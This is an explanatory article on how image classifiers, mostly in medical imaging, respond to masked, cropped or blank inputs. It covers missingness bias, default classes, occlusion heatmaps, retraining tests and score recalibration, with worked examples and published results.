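Most regions were enough to predict sex accurately. The hip socket was the least informative, and two forensic anthropologists did about as well as the network on the same images (they got 77 and 76 per cent correct, and the network got 74). Even for this region, errors were split fairly evenly between the sexes. The slight tilts towards "female" could be chance, because the test set was so small.

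These accuracies are not comparable with those from the PET scans, which show sugar uptake across the whole body at low resolution, not the shape of the bones. Cao and colleagues also used a different network and almost equal numbers of men and women. They did not take a network trained on whole pelvises and test it on the separate regions. But their results show that a network can classify a part without a strong bias toward one sex if it was trained on similar parts.

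### The most common class as the default

A classifier may also favour whichever class was most common in training. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as images become less like the training data, a network's predictions often move towards the constant prediction that would minimise average training error if the network had to ignore its input. With the usual training objective for classifiers, this prediction equals the class frequencies in the training data.

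One proposed mechanism has two parts. First, unfamiliar images tend to produce weaker signals in the network's later layers, so the constants added at each layer increasingly determine the output. Second, those constants together tend to make the network output the class frequencies.

If one training film in ten shows pneumonia, the best constant prediction is a probability of 0.1, or a score of −2.2. Suppose the features in the physician's first film add 4.5, which brings the score to 2.3 and makes the label "pneumonia". If cropping weakens their contribution to 1.0, the score falls to −1.2 and the label becomes "normal". In a classifier trained on equal numbers of both classes, the same weakening would move the predicted probability towards 0.5, which favours neither class.

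Kang and colleagues observed the drift in eight datasets, with both CNNs and transformers. They examined the mechanism more closely in smaller networks, using rotated and noisy images. They found exceptions, such as images deliberately altered to mislead a network, and do not claim to know exactly when the drift occurs. A crop that still resembles the training images may not cause it.

The two kinds of default can give different predictions. In the three-region example, the classes are equally common, so class frequencies imply a probability of 0.5 for a blank film, but the rule with a constant of −3 gives 0.05. At a hospital where most films show disease, a drift towards class frequencies would favour "diseased", while treating missing signs as absent would favour "normal". Feeding the classifier a blank image can help show which default it has, although the green-pixel network shows why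 this check is incomplete.

### Teaching a network what blank means

Developers can include blank images in the training data. Martinsen, Harbitz and Bianchi (2022), in *Age prediction by deep learning applied to Greenland halibut*, did this for a network that estimates a fish's age from its otolith, a stone in the inner ear that grows throughout life. They describe classifiers assigning blank images to the majority class as a common problem. Their network estimated a number instead of a class, and it estimated the average age for a blank image. They had made this output more likely by setting the network's initial output constants to the average ages of male fish, female fish and fish of unknown sex.

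The researchers wanted a neutral blank image because some of their heatmap methods compare each real image with one. They mention an earlier proposal to give blank images their own class, so that the scores for all other classes stay near zero. Instead, they added 50 black images labelled as age zero. No fish in the data was younger than one year, so this label distinguishes black images from real ones. But zero is still an age rather than a label for "unknown", so the model might now underestimate the age of a partly black otolith.

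*Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018) used contradictory labels for blank molecules. Each training batch of 99 examples contained 33 real molecules, 33 blank ones labelled 1 and 33 blank ones labelled 0. The network minimised its error on the blanks by scoring them 0.5.

This method may fix the output for a completely blank image but not for a region shown alone. In the three-region example, the classifier could learn to add 1 to the score for each black region. A blank film would then score 0, and a lone region with a sign would get its correct probability of 0.73. But the classifier could also learn to add 3 only when the whole film is black, which would leave the lone region at 0.27. Both rules fit blank training images equally well. To favour the first rule, developers would need to include partly hidden films in training.

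Another approach adjusts the blank image instead of the network. *Baseline Computation for Attribution Methods Based on Interpolated Inputs* (2022) requires a blank image to give every class the same probability, and notes that it often doesn't. Its method alters the pixels slightly until the probabilities are equal. In one example, the adjusted image still looked black, with values between −5.0 and 5.25 on a scale from 0 to 255. Equal probabilities are only one definition of neutrality, and another is probabilities that match the class frequencies.

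### Blank and missing images in medicine

Some newer medical models take an image and a written question and produce a written answer. Their default answers can depend on the question. Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal (2026), in *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model*, tested one such model, MedGemma, on patches of bowel tissue and on a featureless image, with nine possible classes, including "background".

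One prompt asked for a probability for each of the nine classes and forbade reasoning or choosing an answer. Given the featureless image, the model returned nine zeros every time. Without this ban, the request for nine probabilities never produced all zeros, and a prompt asking for the three most likely classes produced usable probabilities for the same image. The model's response to a blank image therefore depended on the prompt. With the ban, the model also returned zeros for some real patches, mainly in the two classes with the least texture.

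In *MIRAGE* (2026), researchers asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose missing images in five fields, including chest X-rays, brain scans and skin photographs. The model invented findings, and its diagnoses were biased towards disease. Its only information about the patient was the wording of the request, so this result is weak evidence of how an image classifier would respond to a black film.

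In some types of medical image, black is a sign of disease. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pressure recordings from the oesophagus. Low values can mean that the normal muscle contractions are absent, so an all-zero recording resembles a severe disorder. On chest X-rays, a collapsed lung can appear as a missing lung boundary or missing contrast. A classifier that has learned these signs might label a blacked-out region "diseased" even if its default is "normal".

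For heatmaps, Geiger and colleagues recommend comparing the image with a generated healthy version of itself instead of a black image. This avoids the accidental resemblance to disease, but healthy tissue is also evidence against disease. In the three-region example, filling the two hidden regions with healthy tissue would subtract 1 for each, as the black fill did. The region with a sign would still get a probability of 0.27, which is correct if the other two regions are healthy but not if they are unseen.

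## Masks and crops that act as signals

A mask hides part of an image but also adds things the original did not contain, such as black areas, sharp edges and an outline. These can push a classifier's output towards one class. Jain and colleagues named this distortion missingness bias. It comes from how a region is removed rather than from the loss of its content.

A default class of "normal" works differently, because the classifier returns it with any fill that shows no signs of disease. With missingness bias, the fill or the edge of the mask counts as evidence for a class, so hiding the same region in another way can produce a different label. Both can contribute to one error:

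change in score = effect of the lost content + effect of the mask

Suppose the physician masks everything outside the infected lung instead of cropping, and the score falls from 2.3 to −1.2 with a black fill but only to −0.4 with a grey one. Both fills hide the same pixels, so the lost content cannot explain the difference of 0.8, and at least one fill must itself affect the score. Equal scores would not have ruled out such an effect, because both fills leave the same outline, which could change both scores equally.

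Many filters in the first layers of a CNN respond to edges. A simple 3 by 3 filter adds the pixels in its right column and subtracts those in its left column. If the tissue on the right has a brightness of 110 and the tissue on the left 100, the output is 30. If the tissue on the right has a brightness of 100 and the left side is black, the output is 300.

The amount of new edge a mask creates depends heavily on its pattern. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, divides into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Blacking out a random half of these patches creates about 2,900 pixels of new edge. Blacking out the left half hides the same area but creates only 224 pixels of new edge.

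### Mazes and crossword puzzles

Jain and colleagues removed patches of this size from ImageNet photographs. They blacked out the patches for a ResNet-50 and dropped the corresponding tokens for ViT-S, a small vision transformer. For one photograph of a flatworm, the ResNet's label became "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing. The transformer's label stayed "flatworm" or changed to "sea slug".

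The same thing happened across the dataset. On complete photographs, the ResNet's predictions were spread roughly evenly over the classes. With a random half of each photograph blacked out, they piled up on a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The researchers measured the spread by its entropy:

entropy = −Σ p ln p

Here *p* is the share of images that get a particular label, and the sum covers all classes. The entropy is 6.9 if predictions are spread evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and 1.1 if they are spread evenly over only three. The ResNet's entropy dropped sharply as more patches were blacked out, while the transformer's stayed high.

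The network probably labelled the masked flatworm a crossword puzzle because it was classifying the mask, whose scattered black squares look like one. Losing half of the flatworm might make it hard to recognise, but would not make it resemble a crossword puzzle. This is directional bias with a thousand classes instead of two.

The ResNet also changed its predictions quickly when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first. They used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to check whether each changed label was still related to the original. By the time a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet's changed labels were largely unrelated to the originals, while the transformer's were still related.

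The main comparison changes both the network and the method of removal, so it cannot show how much of the transformer's advantage comes from dropping tokens. The ResNet's drift towards predicting mazes is still good evidence of missingness bias, and Jain and colleagues reached similar conclusions with other fills, patch sizes and region shapes.

They then retrained both networks on photographs with a random half of the patches removed. The retrained ResNet changed its predictions much less often when patches were removed, while retraining made little difference to the transformer. A CNN can therefore learn to handle black patches, but training on whole images does not require it to.

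### Explanations that depend on the fill colour

Missingness bias also affects LIME, a popular method for explaining a classifier's output. LIME hides many combinations of image regions, records the classifier's output for each combination and estimates how much each region contributes. If the fill used to hide regions affects the outputs, it also affects these estimates.

Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours and compared the highest-ranked regions for all 28 pairs. They measured agreement as the number of regions on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For example, two lists of 20 regions that share 10 have an agreement of 10/30, or 0.33. The ResNet's lists agreed little more than random ones. The lists for the transformer with dropped tokens always agreed, but only because dropping tokens involves no fill colour.

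Consistent explanations can still be wrong, so the researchers also removed the highest-ranked regions and checked how often the label changed. They used four rankings for each network: its own, one from a network of the same design trained from a different random start, one from the other design, and a random one. For the ResNet, all four rankings gave about the same rate of label changes, because black patches disturbed its predictions so much that the choice of patches hardly mattered. For the transformer, removing regions by its own ranking changed the most labels, while using the random ranking or the ResNet's changed few.

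### A visible tumour labelled "healthy"

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a medical case similar to the physician's. The researchers trained a vision transformer to recognise brain tumours on MRI scans. In their example, the model labels the complete scan "tumor" and gives the same label when only some of the relevant regions are visible. When the researchers black out irrelevant regions, the label changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible.

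Masking also skewed the predictions for other scans towards "healthy", even when the researchers did not mask the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be.

The black background of MRI scans is a possible cause besides missingness bias. Because the training scans contain many black areas without tumours, the network may have learned to treat a black patch as one more region without signs of disease. "Healthy" would then be its default class. Hiding the same regions with several fills, or dropping their tokens, could separate the two causes.

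### Measuring a shift in class frequencies

Sridhar and colleagues measure missingness bias by comparing how often the model outputs each class before and after masking. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

missingness bias = Σ q ln(q / p)

For each class, *p* is its share of the predictions on complete images and *q* its share on masked ones. The unit is the nat when the formula uses natural logarithms. If masking shifts the predictions from 50 per cent "healthy" and 50 per cent "tumour" to 90 and 10, the result is

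0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

The table compares this with three other invented cases.

| "Healthy" on complete images | "Healthy" on masked images | Labels changed | Missingness bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 40% or more | 0.37 |
| 50% | 10% | 40% or more | 0.37 |
| 90% | 50% | 40% or more | 0.51 |
| 50% | 50% | 20% in each direction | 0 |

The measure does not show the direction of the shift, because a shift to 90 per cent "healthy" and one to 10 per cent give the same value. It also misses errors that cancel out. In the last row, masking changes 40 per cent of the labels but leaves their frequencies the same, so the result is zero. That is appropriate for a measure of directional bias, but individual labels can be unreliable even when the value is low.

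A high missingness bias does not prove that the mask distorted anything, either. Suppose half of the scans show a tumour, each tumour fits into one of 16 patches, and someone hides eight patches at random. Half of the tumours disappear. A perfect reader who judges only the visible patches now labels 25 per cent of the scans "tumour" and 75 per cent "healthy", which gives a missingness bias of 0.13. Allowing for hidden tumours would not change these labels. Of every 75 scans without a visible tumour, 25 have a hidden one, so the probability of a tumour is one third, and "healthy" is the right label at a threshold of 0.5.

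The measure therefore combines missingness bias, as defined here, with the effect that losing evidence should have. The skew that remained when the central patches were visible is better evidence of a fault than the measure's value alone.

### Correcting the outputs

To reduce the bias, Sridhar and colleagues leave the network unchanged and adjust its scores. Their method, MCal, computes

corrected scores = Wz + b

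where *z* is the list of scores for all classes, *W* is a square table of weights and *b* is a list of constants. The constants can raise or lower the score of each class. The weights can stretch the scores and let each corrected score depend on those of the other classes. The brain scans have four classes (three types of tumour and "no tumor"), so the method has to find 16 weights and 4 constants.

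The researchers fit these numbers on pairs of complete and masked images. The corrected scores for the masked image should reproduce the label that the network gave the complete one. This fitting problem is convex, which means that any solution that no small change can improve is also the best one overall. (There can be several equally good solutions, since adding the same number to every constant changes nothing.)

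They recommend a separate correction for each proportion of hidden patches. In the three-region example, the classifier's score was 1 point too low with one region hidden and 2 points too low with two hidden, so no single constant could correct both.

The team tested the method on the brain scans, chest X-rays from CheXpert and breast tissue images from BreakHis. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* gives the following values of the measure, where lower is better.

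| Method | Brain MRI | CheXpert | BreakHis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black fill, no correction | 0.118 | 0.170 | 0.187 |
| Mean colour as the fill | 0.151 | 0.097 | 0.420 |
| Retraining on masked images | 0.0007 | 0.027 | 0.022 |
| Transformer modified to ignore hidden patches | 0.140 | 0.150 | 0.154 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.116 | 0.165 | 0.186 |
| Platt scaling | 0.127 | 0.202 | 0.166 |
| MCal | 0.0074 | 0.0088 | 0.0043 |

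In a balanced two-class problem, a value of 0.118 corresponds roughly to a shift from 50/50 to 74/26, and MCal's 0.0074 to a shift from 50/50 to 56/44. MCal had the lowest value on CheXpert and BreakHis, but retraining did better on the brain scans. Filling with the mean colour helped on CheXpert but made results worse on the other two datasets.

Temperature scaling divides all scores by the same positive number, which cannot change the label, so its values should equal those without correction. They differ by up to 0.005. Different random masks could explain this, so small differences elsewhere in the table may not mean much.

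Platt scaling adjusts each class separately, with its own weight and constant. The constants could have corrected a simple shift, but Platt scaling hardly helped. Either the shift was more complicated, or the researchers fitted the two methods differently.

The comparison with retraining also favours MCal, because MCal had a separate correction for each share of hidden patches. The retrained network had to handle every share after training with each patch hidden half of the time. When Sridhar and colleagues used a single MCal correction for all shares, it typically did worse than retraining.

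The team report that MCal also improved accuracy at all levels of masking, which matters because matching class frequencies is of little use if the labels are wrong. However, MCal learns from the network's own labels for complete images, so it can reproduce the network's mistakes.

They also report that MCal improves the explanations produced by LIME and SHAP. On the brain scans, the output for the highest-ranked regions alone was closer to the original output when MCal was used. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because MCal learns to restore the original label whichever patches are hidden. The outputs for masked images should therefore move closer to the original ones even if the ranking of the regions has not improved.

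### Is the fault deep or superficial?

The two studies' results on dropping tokens appear to conflict. Jain and colleagues found that dropping them avoids missingness bias. Sridhar and colleagues modified their transformer in the same way but saw only small improvements on CheXpert and BreakHis and a slight deterioration on the brain scans.

The choice of classes may explain part of the difference. Medical datasets often have a class that means "nothing is wrong here", but ImageNet has none. Dropping tokens removes the fill and its edges, but not a model's tendency to output "healthy" when signs of disease are missing. It also cannot restore a tumour that the mask hides, and the measure counts the model's proper response to the missing tumour as bias.

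The size of the hidden regions may also matter. Sridhar and colleagues varied the masking in steps of one sixteenth, which suggests that they divided each image into 16 large patches. One patch could cover a whole tumour. Jain and colleagues used much smaller patches, so randomly removing half of them usually left part of every large object visible.

Either explanation would allow both results to be correct. To test them, researchers could drop tokens only where an expert has confirmed there is no tumour. Any shift towards "healthy" would then come from something other than hidden tumours or the fill.

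The researchers also disagree about how deep the problem goes. Sridhar and colleagues call the bias superficial because they could largely correct it by adjusting the scores. They argue that retraining or redesigning the network is often unnecessary, but accept that some types of model may be harder to correct.

MCal can work only if the scores for masked images still contain enough information to tell the classes apart. In a test on invented data with three classes, masking shifted the scores but did not completely mix the classes, and MCal raised the accuracy from 59 to 93 per cent. The six cropped films in the physician's table are a simpler case, because adding 3.5 to every score restores all the original labels.

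Adjusting the scores would be less useful for the chest X-ray models that Sourget and colleagues tested on lung cut-outs, where the AUC for fluid around the lung was 0.47. Correcting a single score *z* to *az* + *b* leaves the AUC unchanged if *a* is positive. Using the scores for the other conditions as well might help a little, but the models had apparently lost most of the useful information before the last step. The AUC on the masked images therefore helps to show whether the fault lies in the last step or earlier.

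MCal is also untested on the problem that Jain and colleagues described. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it would need 1,001,000 weights and constants. Sridhar and colleagues warn that MCal may overfit when there are many classes, and they suggest using fewer weights in such cases.

A related recalibration method, ReCalX, corrects a model's confidence instead of class frequencies. The paper that proposes it, *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025), reports that models systematically give unreliable probabilities for the altered images that explanation methods use. A model can be overconfident without favouring either class, so correcting its confidence may not remove a bias towards one class.

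### Outlines that give away the label

A mask's shape can also reveal the label. Blacking out a bird exactly along its outline leaves a bird-shaped hole. Rong and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that the shape of the removed area carried information about the class, whatever the values of its pixels had been, and that this kind of leakage strongly affects tests that evaluate explanations by removing pixels.

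The glaucoma models of Sourget and colleagues may have used such information. The AUC was 0.78 for models trained and tested on the optic disc cut out along its exact outline, but 0.64 when the cut-out was a rectangle around the disc. The rectangle contains everything in the exact cut-out and some surrounding retina, so missing parts of the eye can't explain the lower AUC. When the disc was hidden instead, the AUC was 0.58 with an exact mask and 0.44 with a rectangle.

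In both cases, the exact outline added 0.14, perhaps because it shows the size and shape of the disc more clearly. But the dataset was small, and the surrounding retina in the rectangle may just have interfered with the models' predictions.

Sourget and colleagues then enlarged the masks for only one class at a time, either the glaucoma images or the healthy ones. For models trained with the disc hidden, enlarging the masks on glaucoma images raised the AUC up to an enlargement factor of 150, beyond which the AUC began to fall. For models trained on the disc alone, the AUC reached 1.0 at the smallest factor, 5, and stayed there up to 500. They do not state which class they enlarged for this second result, but it was probably glaucoma, because the preceding sentence in the paper concerns glaucoma images.

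The disease had not become easier to see, so the models were responding to the change in the mask. Sourget and colleagues conclude that disc size affects the output, which is plausible because a larger cut-out looks like a larger disc. But the models may instead have responded to the size of the black area. Enlarging the cut-out also reveals a ring of retina that the training images never showed, and this ring may have raised the glaucoma score.

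Disc size would have to differ greatly between the classes to separate them this well on its own. If size were normally distributed with the same mean and spread in both classes, enlarging the discs in one class by one standard deviation would give an AUC of 0.76, and an AUC of 0.99 would take about 3.3 standard deviations. In one of the team's chest X-rays, the mask covered the whole film at a factor of about 300, so a factor of 5 is probably a small step. The ring of retina or the altered edge is therefore a more likely explanation for the sudden jump to 1.0.

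One could test whether the models use the mask or the size of the disc by giving every image a circular window of the same size, large enough for any disc. The mask would then contain no information about the label, but the size of the disc would remain visible. If the models still favoured "glaucoma" for large discs, they would be using disc size rather than the mask.

Disc size can differ between patients and healthy people in a dataset. In *Optimization Strategies for Bruch’s Membrane Opening Minimum Rim Area Calculation*, the average disc area was 1.97 square millimetres in glaucoma patients and 2.36 in the comparison group. If the areas were normally distributed with the reported spreads, size alone would give an AUC of about 0.68.

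In that study, small discs were associated with glaucoma, whereas the models of Sourget and colleagues apparently associated large discs with it. A classifier that relied on disc size could therefore favour the wrong class in other patients. Sourget and colleagues warn of this risk for underrepresented populations, because disc size also varies between populations.

### Crops that change the scale

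A crop without padding has no fill or black edge, but enlarging it changes the apparent size of everything in it. That change can act as a signal if magnification predicted the label in training. Suppose a skin clinic takes close-ups three times as often for malignant lesions as for benign ones. Like the portable X-ray machine, a close-up then triples the odds of malignancy, which adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to the score.

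Cropping and enlarging ordinary photographs makes them all look like close-ups. A classifier that had learned to treat close-ups as a sign of malignancy might add 1.1 to the log-odds for every crop, which would raise a lesion's probability from 0.33 to 0.60 and get it labeled "malignant". As with the cropped films, the shift would not change the AUC.

Ordinary training can also create a mismatch in scale. Developers often train networks on random crops enlarged to a standard size, each with the label of the whole photograph. In *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, Touvron and colleagues (2019) showed that objects therefore tend to look larger in training than in testing, and that training at a lower resolution than is used for testing can improve accuracy.

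A network trained on such crops is not strictly a whole-image classifier, and it should classify enlarged parts better. Many medical networks are not trained this way. Sourget and colleagues, for example, varied the rotation, mirroring and brightness of their training images, but not the magnification.

Cropping can also help, because it gives a small structure more pixels. *Discriminative-Region Multi-Label Classification of Ultra-Widefield Fundus Images* compares square crops with complete photographs that show an unusually large area of the retina. Each crop's side length is a multiple of a reference length, *d*. The table gives the AUC for suspected glaucoma.

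| Area around the optic disc | AUC |
|---|---|
| Side of 2*d* | 0.926 |
| Side of 2.5*d* | 0.943 |
| Side of 3*d* | 0.951 |
| Side of 3.5*d* | 0.949 |
| Side of 4*d* | 0.948 |
| Entire photograph | 0.889 |

Every crop did better than the whole photograph, but the tightest crop improved results the least. For two diseases of the macula, the average AUC was 0.955 to 0.960 with crops and 0.943 with the whole photograph. If a separate model was trained for each crop size, these results show only that crops can contain enough information to detect these diseases.

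The exact position of a crop can also affect how a network classifies it. In *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, Srivastava and colleagues (2019) compared pairs of crops from everyday photographs that differed by a single row or column of pixels, and found many pairs in which a network classified one crop correctly and the other incorrectly. People also have trouble recognising very small crops after slight changes, but the effect was much stronger in the networks and often occurred with larger crops.

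Such flips make the label of a single crop unreliable, but they don't necessarily bias it in one direction, because they can go either way. The physician could shift the frame around the lung by a few pixels in each direction and repeat the test. If the labels kept changing, the original "normal" would be weak evidence about the lung. If they all stayed "normal", the exact position of the frame would be an unlikely cause of that label, but the change of scale could still have caused it.

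## What occlusion tests can and cannot show

To look for the cause, the physician could return to the complete film, cover one area at a time and see how the pneumonia score changes. According to Hemelings and colleagues, most studies that try to explain glaucoma classifiers use some form of this test.

### A grey square moved across the image

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used the test to find out whether a CNN recognised the object in a photograph or only its surroundings. The procedure has five steps:

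1. Run the complete image through the classifier and record the score of the correct class.
2. Cover the top left corner with a grey square and run the altered image through the same classifier.
3. Subtract the new score from the original one to get the drop for that position.
4. Move the square a fixed distance to the right and repeat, row by row, until it has covered the whole image.
5. Colour each position by its drop to make a heatmap.

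In *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation*, Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues (2020) moved an occluding square of 128 by 128 pixels across the image in steps of 32 pixels. On a 512-by-512-pixel image, that gives 13 positions in each direction, or 169 altered images. Neighbouring squares overlap, so the heatmap cannot show details much smaller than the square. They repeated the test with squares of 64 and 256 pixels.

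Zeiler and Fergus also mapped the most probable label for each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and the label changed to "tennis ball". This second map is useful for studying directional bias because it shows which class gains when a region is covered. The new label also reasonably describes what remained visible. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network was locating the objects, but they showed only three photographs, which is too few to tell how often this holds.

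The choice between probabilities and scores for the heatmap matters because a class's probability can fall when only another class's score has changed. Suppose the scores are 5 for "Pomeranian" and 3 for "tennis ball", with no other classes, so the probability of "Pomeranian" is 0.88. If covering the face lowers the "Pomeranian" score to 2, the probability falls to 0.27. If the grey square instead raises the "tennis ball" score to 6, the probability also falls to 0.27, although the evidence for the dog has not changed. Seijdel and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by using the scores before the softmax function.

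### Four assumptions

The usual conclusion from such a heatmap is that the score fell when the square covered a region, so the evidence was there. People often draw the reverse conclusion too, that a region with no drop contained no evidence. These conclusions rest on four assumptions:

- The fill adds no evidence of its own and removes all the evidence underneath.
- The classifier treats the visible remainder as it did before.
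- No other region contains the same evidence.
- The evidence the classifier uses is evidence a doctor should use.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes failures that come from the design of an explanation method, such as what it uses to fill an occluded region, from those intrinsic to the problem. A better fill can help with the first kind, but redundancy between two regions is of the second kind, and no fill can reduce it.

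The fill used to cover part of an image can hide too little or alter the image too much. *LIMEtree* (2020) hid segments of a photograph of a husky. When each segment was filled with its own average colour, the classifier still gave "Eskimo dog" a probability of 77 per cent, probably because the averages left a coarse picture of the dog. A black fill changed the prediction drastically. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight fills and also found that segment averages hid less from the classifier than any single colour. The difference grew as the segments became smaller, because small segments are nearly uniform in colour and averaging changes them little.

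Blurring has a similar weakness. *IBO* (2024), a study of tissue images, notes that blurring removes fine detail but preserves the overall structure. On a chest X-ray, a blur that erases a small nodule might leave a large white patch of pneumonia almost unchanged. A small drop in the classifier's score after blurring the patch would therefore be weak evidence about whether the classifier uses it.

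The two-region example violates the second assumption, because hiding the reference surface changes what the brightness of the other region implies. A region can also be evidence against the correct class, so that covering it raises the score. Seijdel and colleagues placed objects on mismatched backgrounds and found that adding noise to the background improved recognition.

They also compared networks with different numbers of layers. Covering the background had less effect on deeper networks, which they took as a sign that these networks separate objects from backgrounds better. But when the background was plain or suited the object, covering the object also had less effect on deeper networks. Greater tolerance of grey squares could explain both results. Their conclusion has better support from another experiment, in which deeper networks lost less accuracy when the background did not suit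 the object.

### Regions that can replace each other

Suppose a patient has pneumonia in both lungs and the classifier's score is the larger of two numbers, one for each lung:

z = max(left, right)

If each lung contributes 3 when visible and 0 when hidden, the scores are as follows.

| Visible | Left | Right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both lungs | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Right lung only | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Left lung only | 3 | 0 | 3 |
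| Neither lung | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hiding either lung alone does not change the classifier's score, but hiding both removes it entirely. A heatmap made by moving a small grey square across the image would be blank, and someone might wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores the lungs.

If the evidence is unequal, say 3 on the left and 2 on the right, hiding the left lung lowers the score by only 1, and hiding the right lung still has no effect. A hide-one test therefore measures what a region adds to the rest of the image. A show-only test would give scores of 3 and 2, which are closer to what each lung contains, but it requires hiding much more of the film.

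*Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) tested explanation methods on images with two patches, either of which was enough for the same prediction. One method, Extremal Perturbation, searches for the smallest region that preserves the output. It tended to select only one of the two patches, although they were equally important. Gradient-based methods, which measure the effect of tiny changes to the pixels, have a related problem that *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) calls saturation. If the output has reached its ceiling, a tiny change to either patch has no effect.

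Hiding regions in combination solves the problem in principle. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) points out that Shapley values are a form of occlusion analysis that uses many patterns of hidden regions. In the example with 3 and 2, the left lung adds 3 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 2. The right lung adds 2 or 0, so its value is 1. But the number of patterns doubles with each added region. An image with 196 patches has about 10⁵⁹ patterns, so programs have to estimate the values from a sample. Every pattern also needs a fill, so the first assumption still applies.

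### What retraining adds

A classifier's accuracy may fall on masked images because the mask removes useful information or because the classifier wasn't trained on masked images. Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR (remove and retrain) to control for this lack of training. It ranks the pixels of every training and test image by importance, replaces the highest-ranked ones with the average colour, and trains new networks from scratch on the altered images. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall quickly as more pixels are replaced.

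Their most striking result came from removing pixels at random. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* gives these accuracies for ImageNet:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete images | 76.68% |
| 90% of pixels replaced, fixed model | 0.5% |
| 90% of pixels replaced, retrained model | 63.53% |

The remaining tenth of the pixels contained enough information to reach most of the original accuracy, but the fixed model could hardly use it. Someone who saw only the fixed model's result would greatly overestimate how much information the missing pixels carried.

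However, retraining without a region does not show how much the original classifier relied on it. Suppose the physician's classifier relied entirely on the letters in the corner of the film. A new classifier trained on films without the letters could learn to recognise the infection instead, and its accuracy might barely fall. The test would then make the letters look unimportant, although the first classifier had used nothing else.

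Hooker and colleagues' own test on artificial data shows the same difference. Each example has 16 features:

feature = a × z/10 + d × shared noise + own noise/10

The label is positive if *z* is above 0. The weight *a* is non-zero for only four features, so the other 12 contain no information about the label. The researchers removed these 12 first, to imitate the worst possible ranking. A fixed linear model quickly lost accuracy, while retrained models lost none until the researchers began removing the informative features.

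The researchers take this to mean that the fixed-model test wrongly gives a bad ranking a good score. But the 12 features contain the same noise as the four informative ones, so they act as suppressor variables. A linear model fitted to all 16 will normally use them to subtract the noise, so the fixed model probably did depend on them. After retraining, the model can cancel the noise using the four informative features alone, because each contains it in a different proportion. The ranking may still have been a good guide to what the first model used, even though it was a bad guide to where the label information was.

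Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy can hide a feature's importance until all its substitutes are gone. They therefore recommend removing different proportions of pixels and looking for sudden drops in accuracy. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found a persistent bias in favour of blurry heatmaps. One possible reason is that a network can infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, whereas using a blurry map removes whole patches.

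### Eye photographs with the centre covered

Hemelings and colleagues tested models with and without retraining on the same retinal photographs, so the two sets of results can be compared directly. With the central 60 per cent covered, the R² for the cup-to-disc ratio was 0.37 with retraining and 0.17 without it. With the central 20 per cent covered, the R² without retraining was 0. For glaucoma, retraining made little difference to the AUC.

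The choice of measure could explain this contrast, because a uniform shift lowers R² but not the AUC. The usual formula for R² shows how large the shift would have to be:

R² = 1 − (variance of the errors + average error²) / variance of the true values

A shift of *b* standard deviations lowers R² by b², so a drop from 0.37 to 0.17 would take a shift of about 0.45 standard deviations. Always guessing the average ratio gives a typical error of 0.19. If the ratios are roughly normally distributed, this suggests a standard deviation of about 0.24, which makes the shift about 0.11. A fixed network that ranked the eyes as well as the retrained one but overestimated every ratio by 0.11 would produce the whole gap.

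The network may have treated the 20 per cent circle as an enlarged cup, which could cause such a shift. The disc's vertical diameter averaged about 23 per cent of the image size, so the circle would leave a ring of disc only about 8 pixels wide in a 512-pixel image, similar to the thin rim around the cup in advanced glaucoma. The network would then estimate a ratio of about 20/23, or 0.87, for an average disc, well above the dataset's mean of 0.67. The largest circle hides the ring, which could explain why it did less harm. But this is only a guess, because a real cup is pale and the circle is black.

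The explanation also depends on how the researchers calculated R². Some programs report the squared correlation, which, like the AUC, doesn't change when all the values shift by the same amount. The published figures for the retrained networks fit both definitions, since squaring their correlations of 0.88 and 0.62 gives 0.77 and 0.38.

The tasks also differ. With 60 per cent covered, the retrained glaucoma classifier had an AUC of about 0.88, down from 0.94 for complete photographs, while R² for the ratio fell by more than half. Evidence of glaucoma appears to be spread across the retina, and Hemelings and colleagues suggest that the classifier detects subtle changes in the nerve fibre layer. A network trained to estimate the ratio is less likely to learn such indirect signs if its training photographs show the disc.

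The two results also use different units of analysis. R² is calculated across individual photographs, whereas the AUC is calculated across patients, using the highest score among each patient's photographs. Patients had nearly four photographs on average, so an error in one may not have affected the patient's score.

Both explanations probably contribute, but the published figures cannot show how much each does. It would help to know the fixed networks' correlation between estimated and true ratios, and the fixed glaucoma classifier's sensitivity and specificity at its original threshold. If the correlation with 60 per cent covered were close to the retrained network's 0.62, a shift would be the better explanation.

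Hemelings and colleagues also trained the fixed networks with cutout, a technique that hides random patches of the training images. A network trained without cutout might have done worse on the covered photographs.

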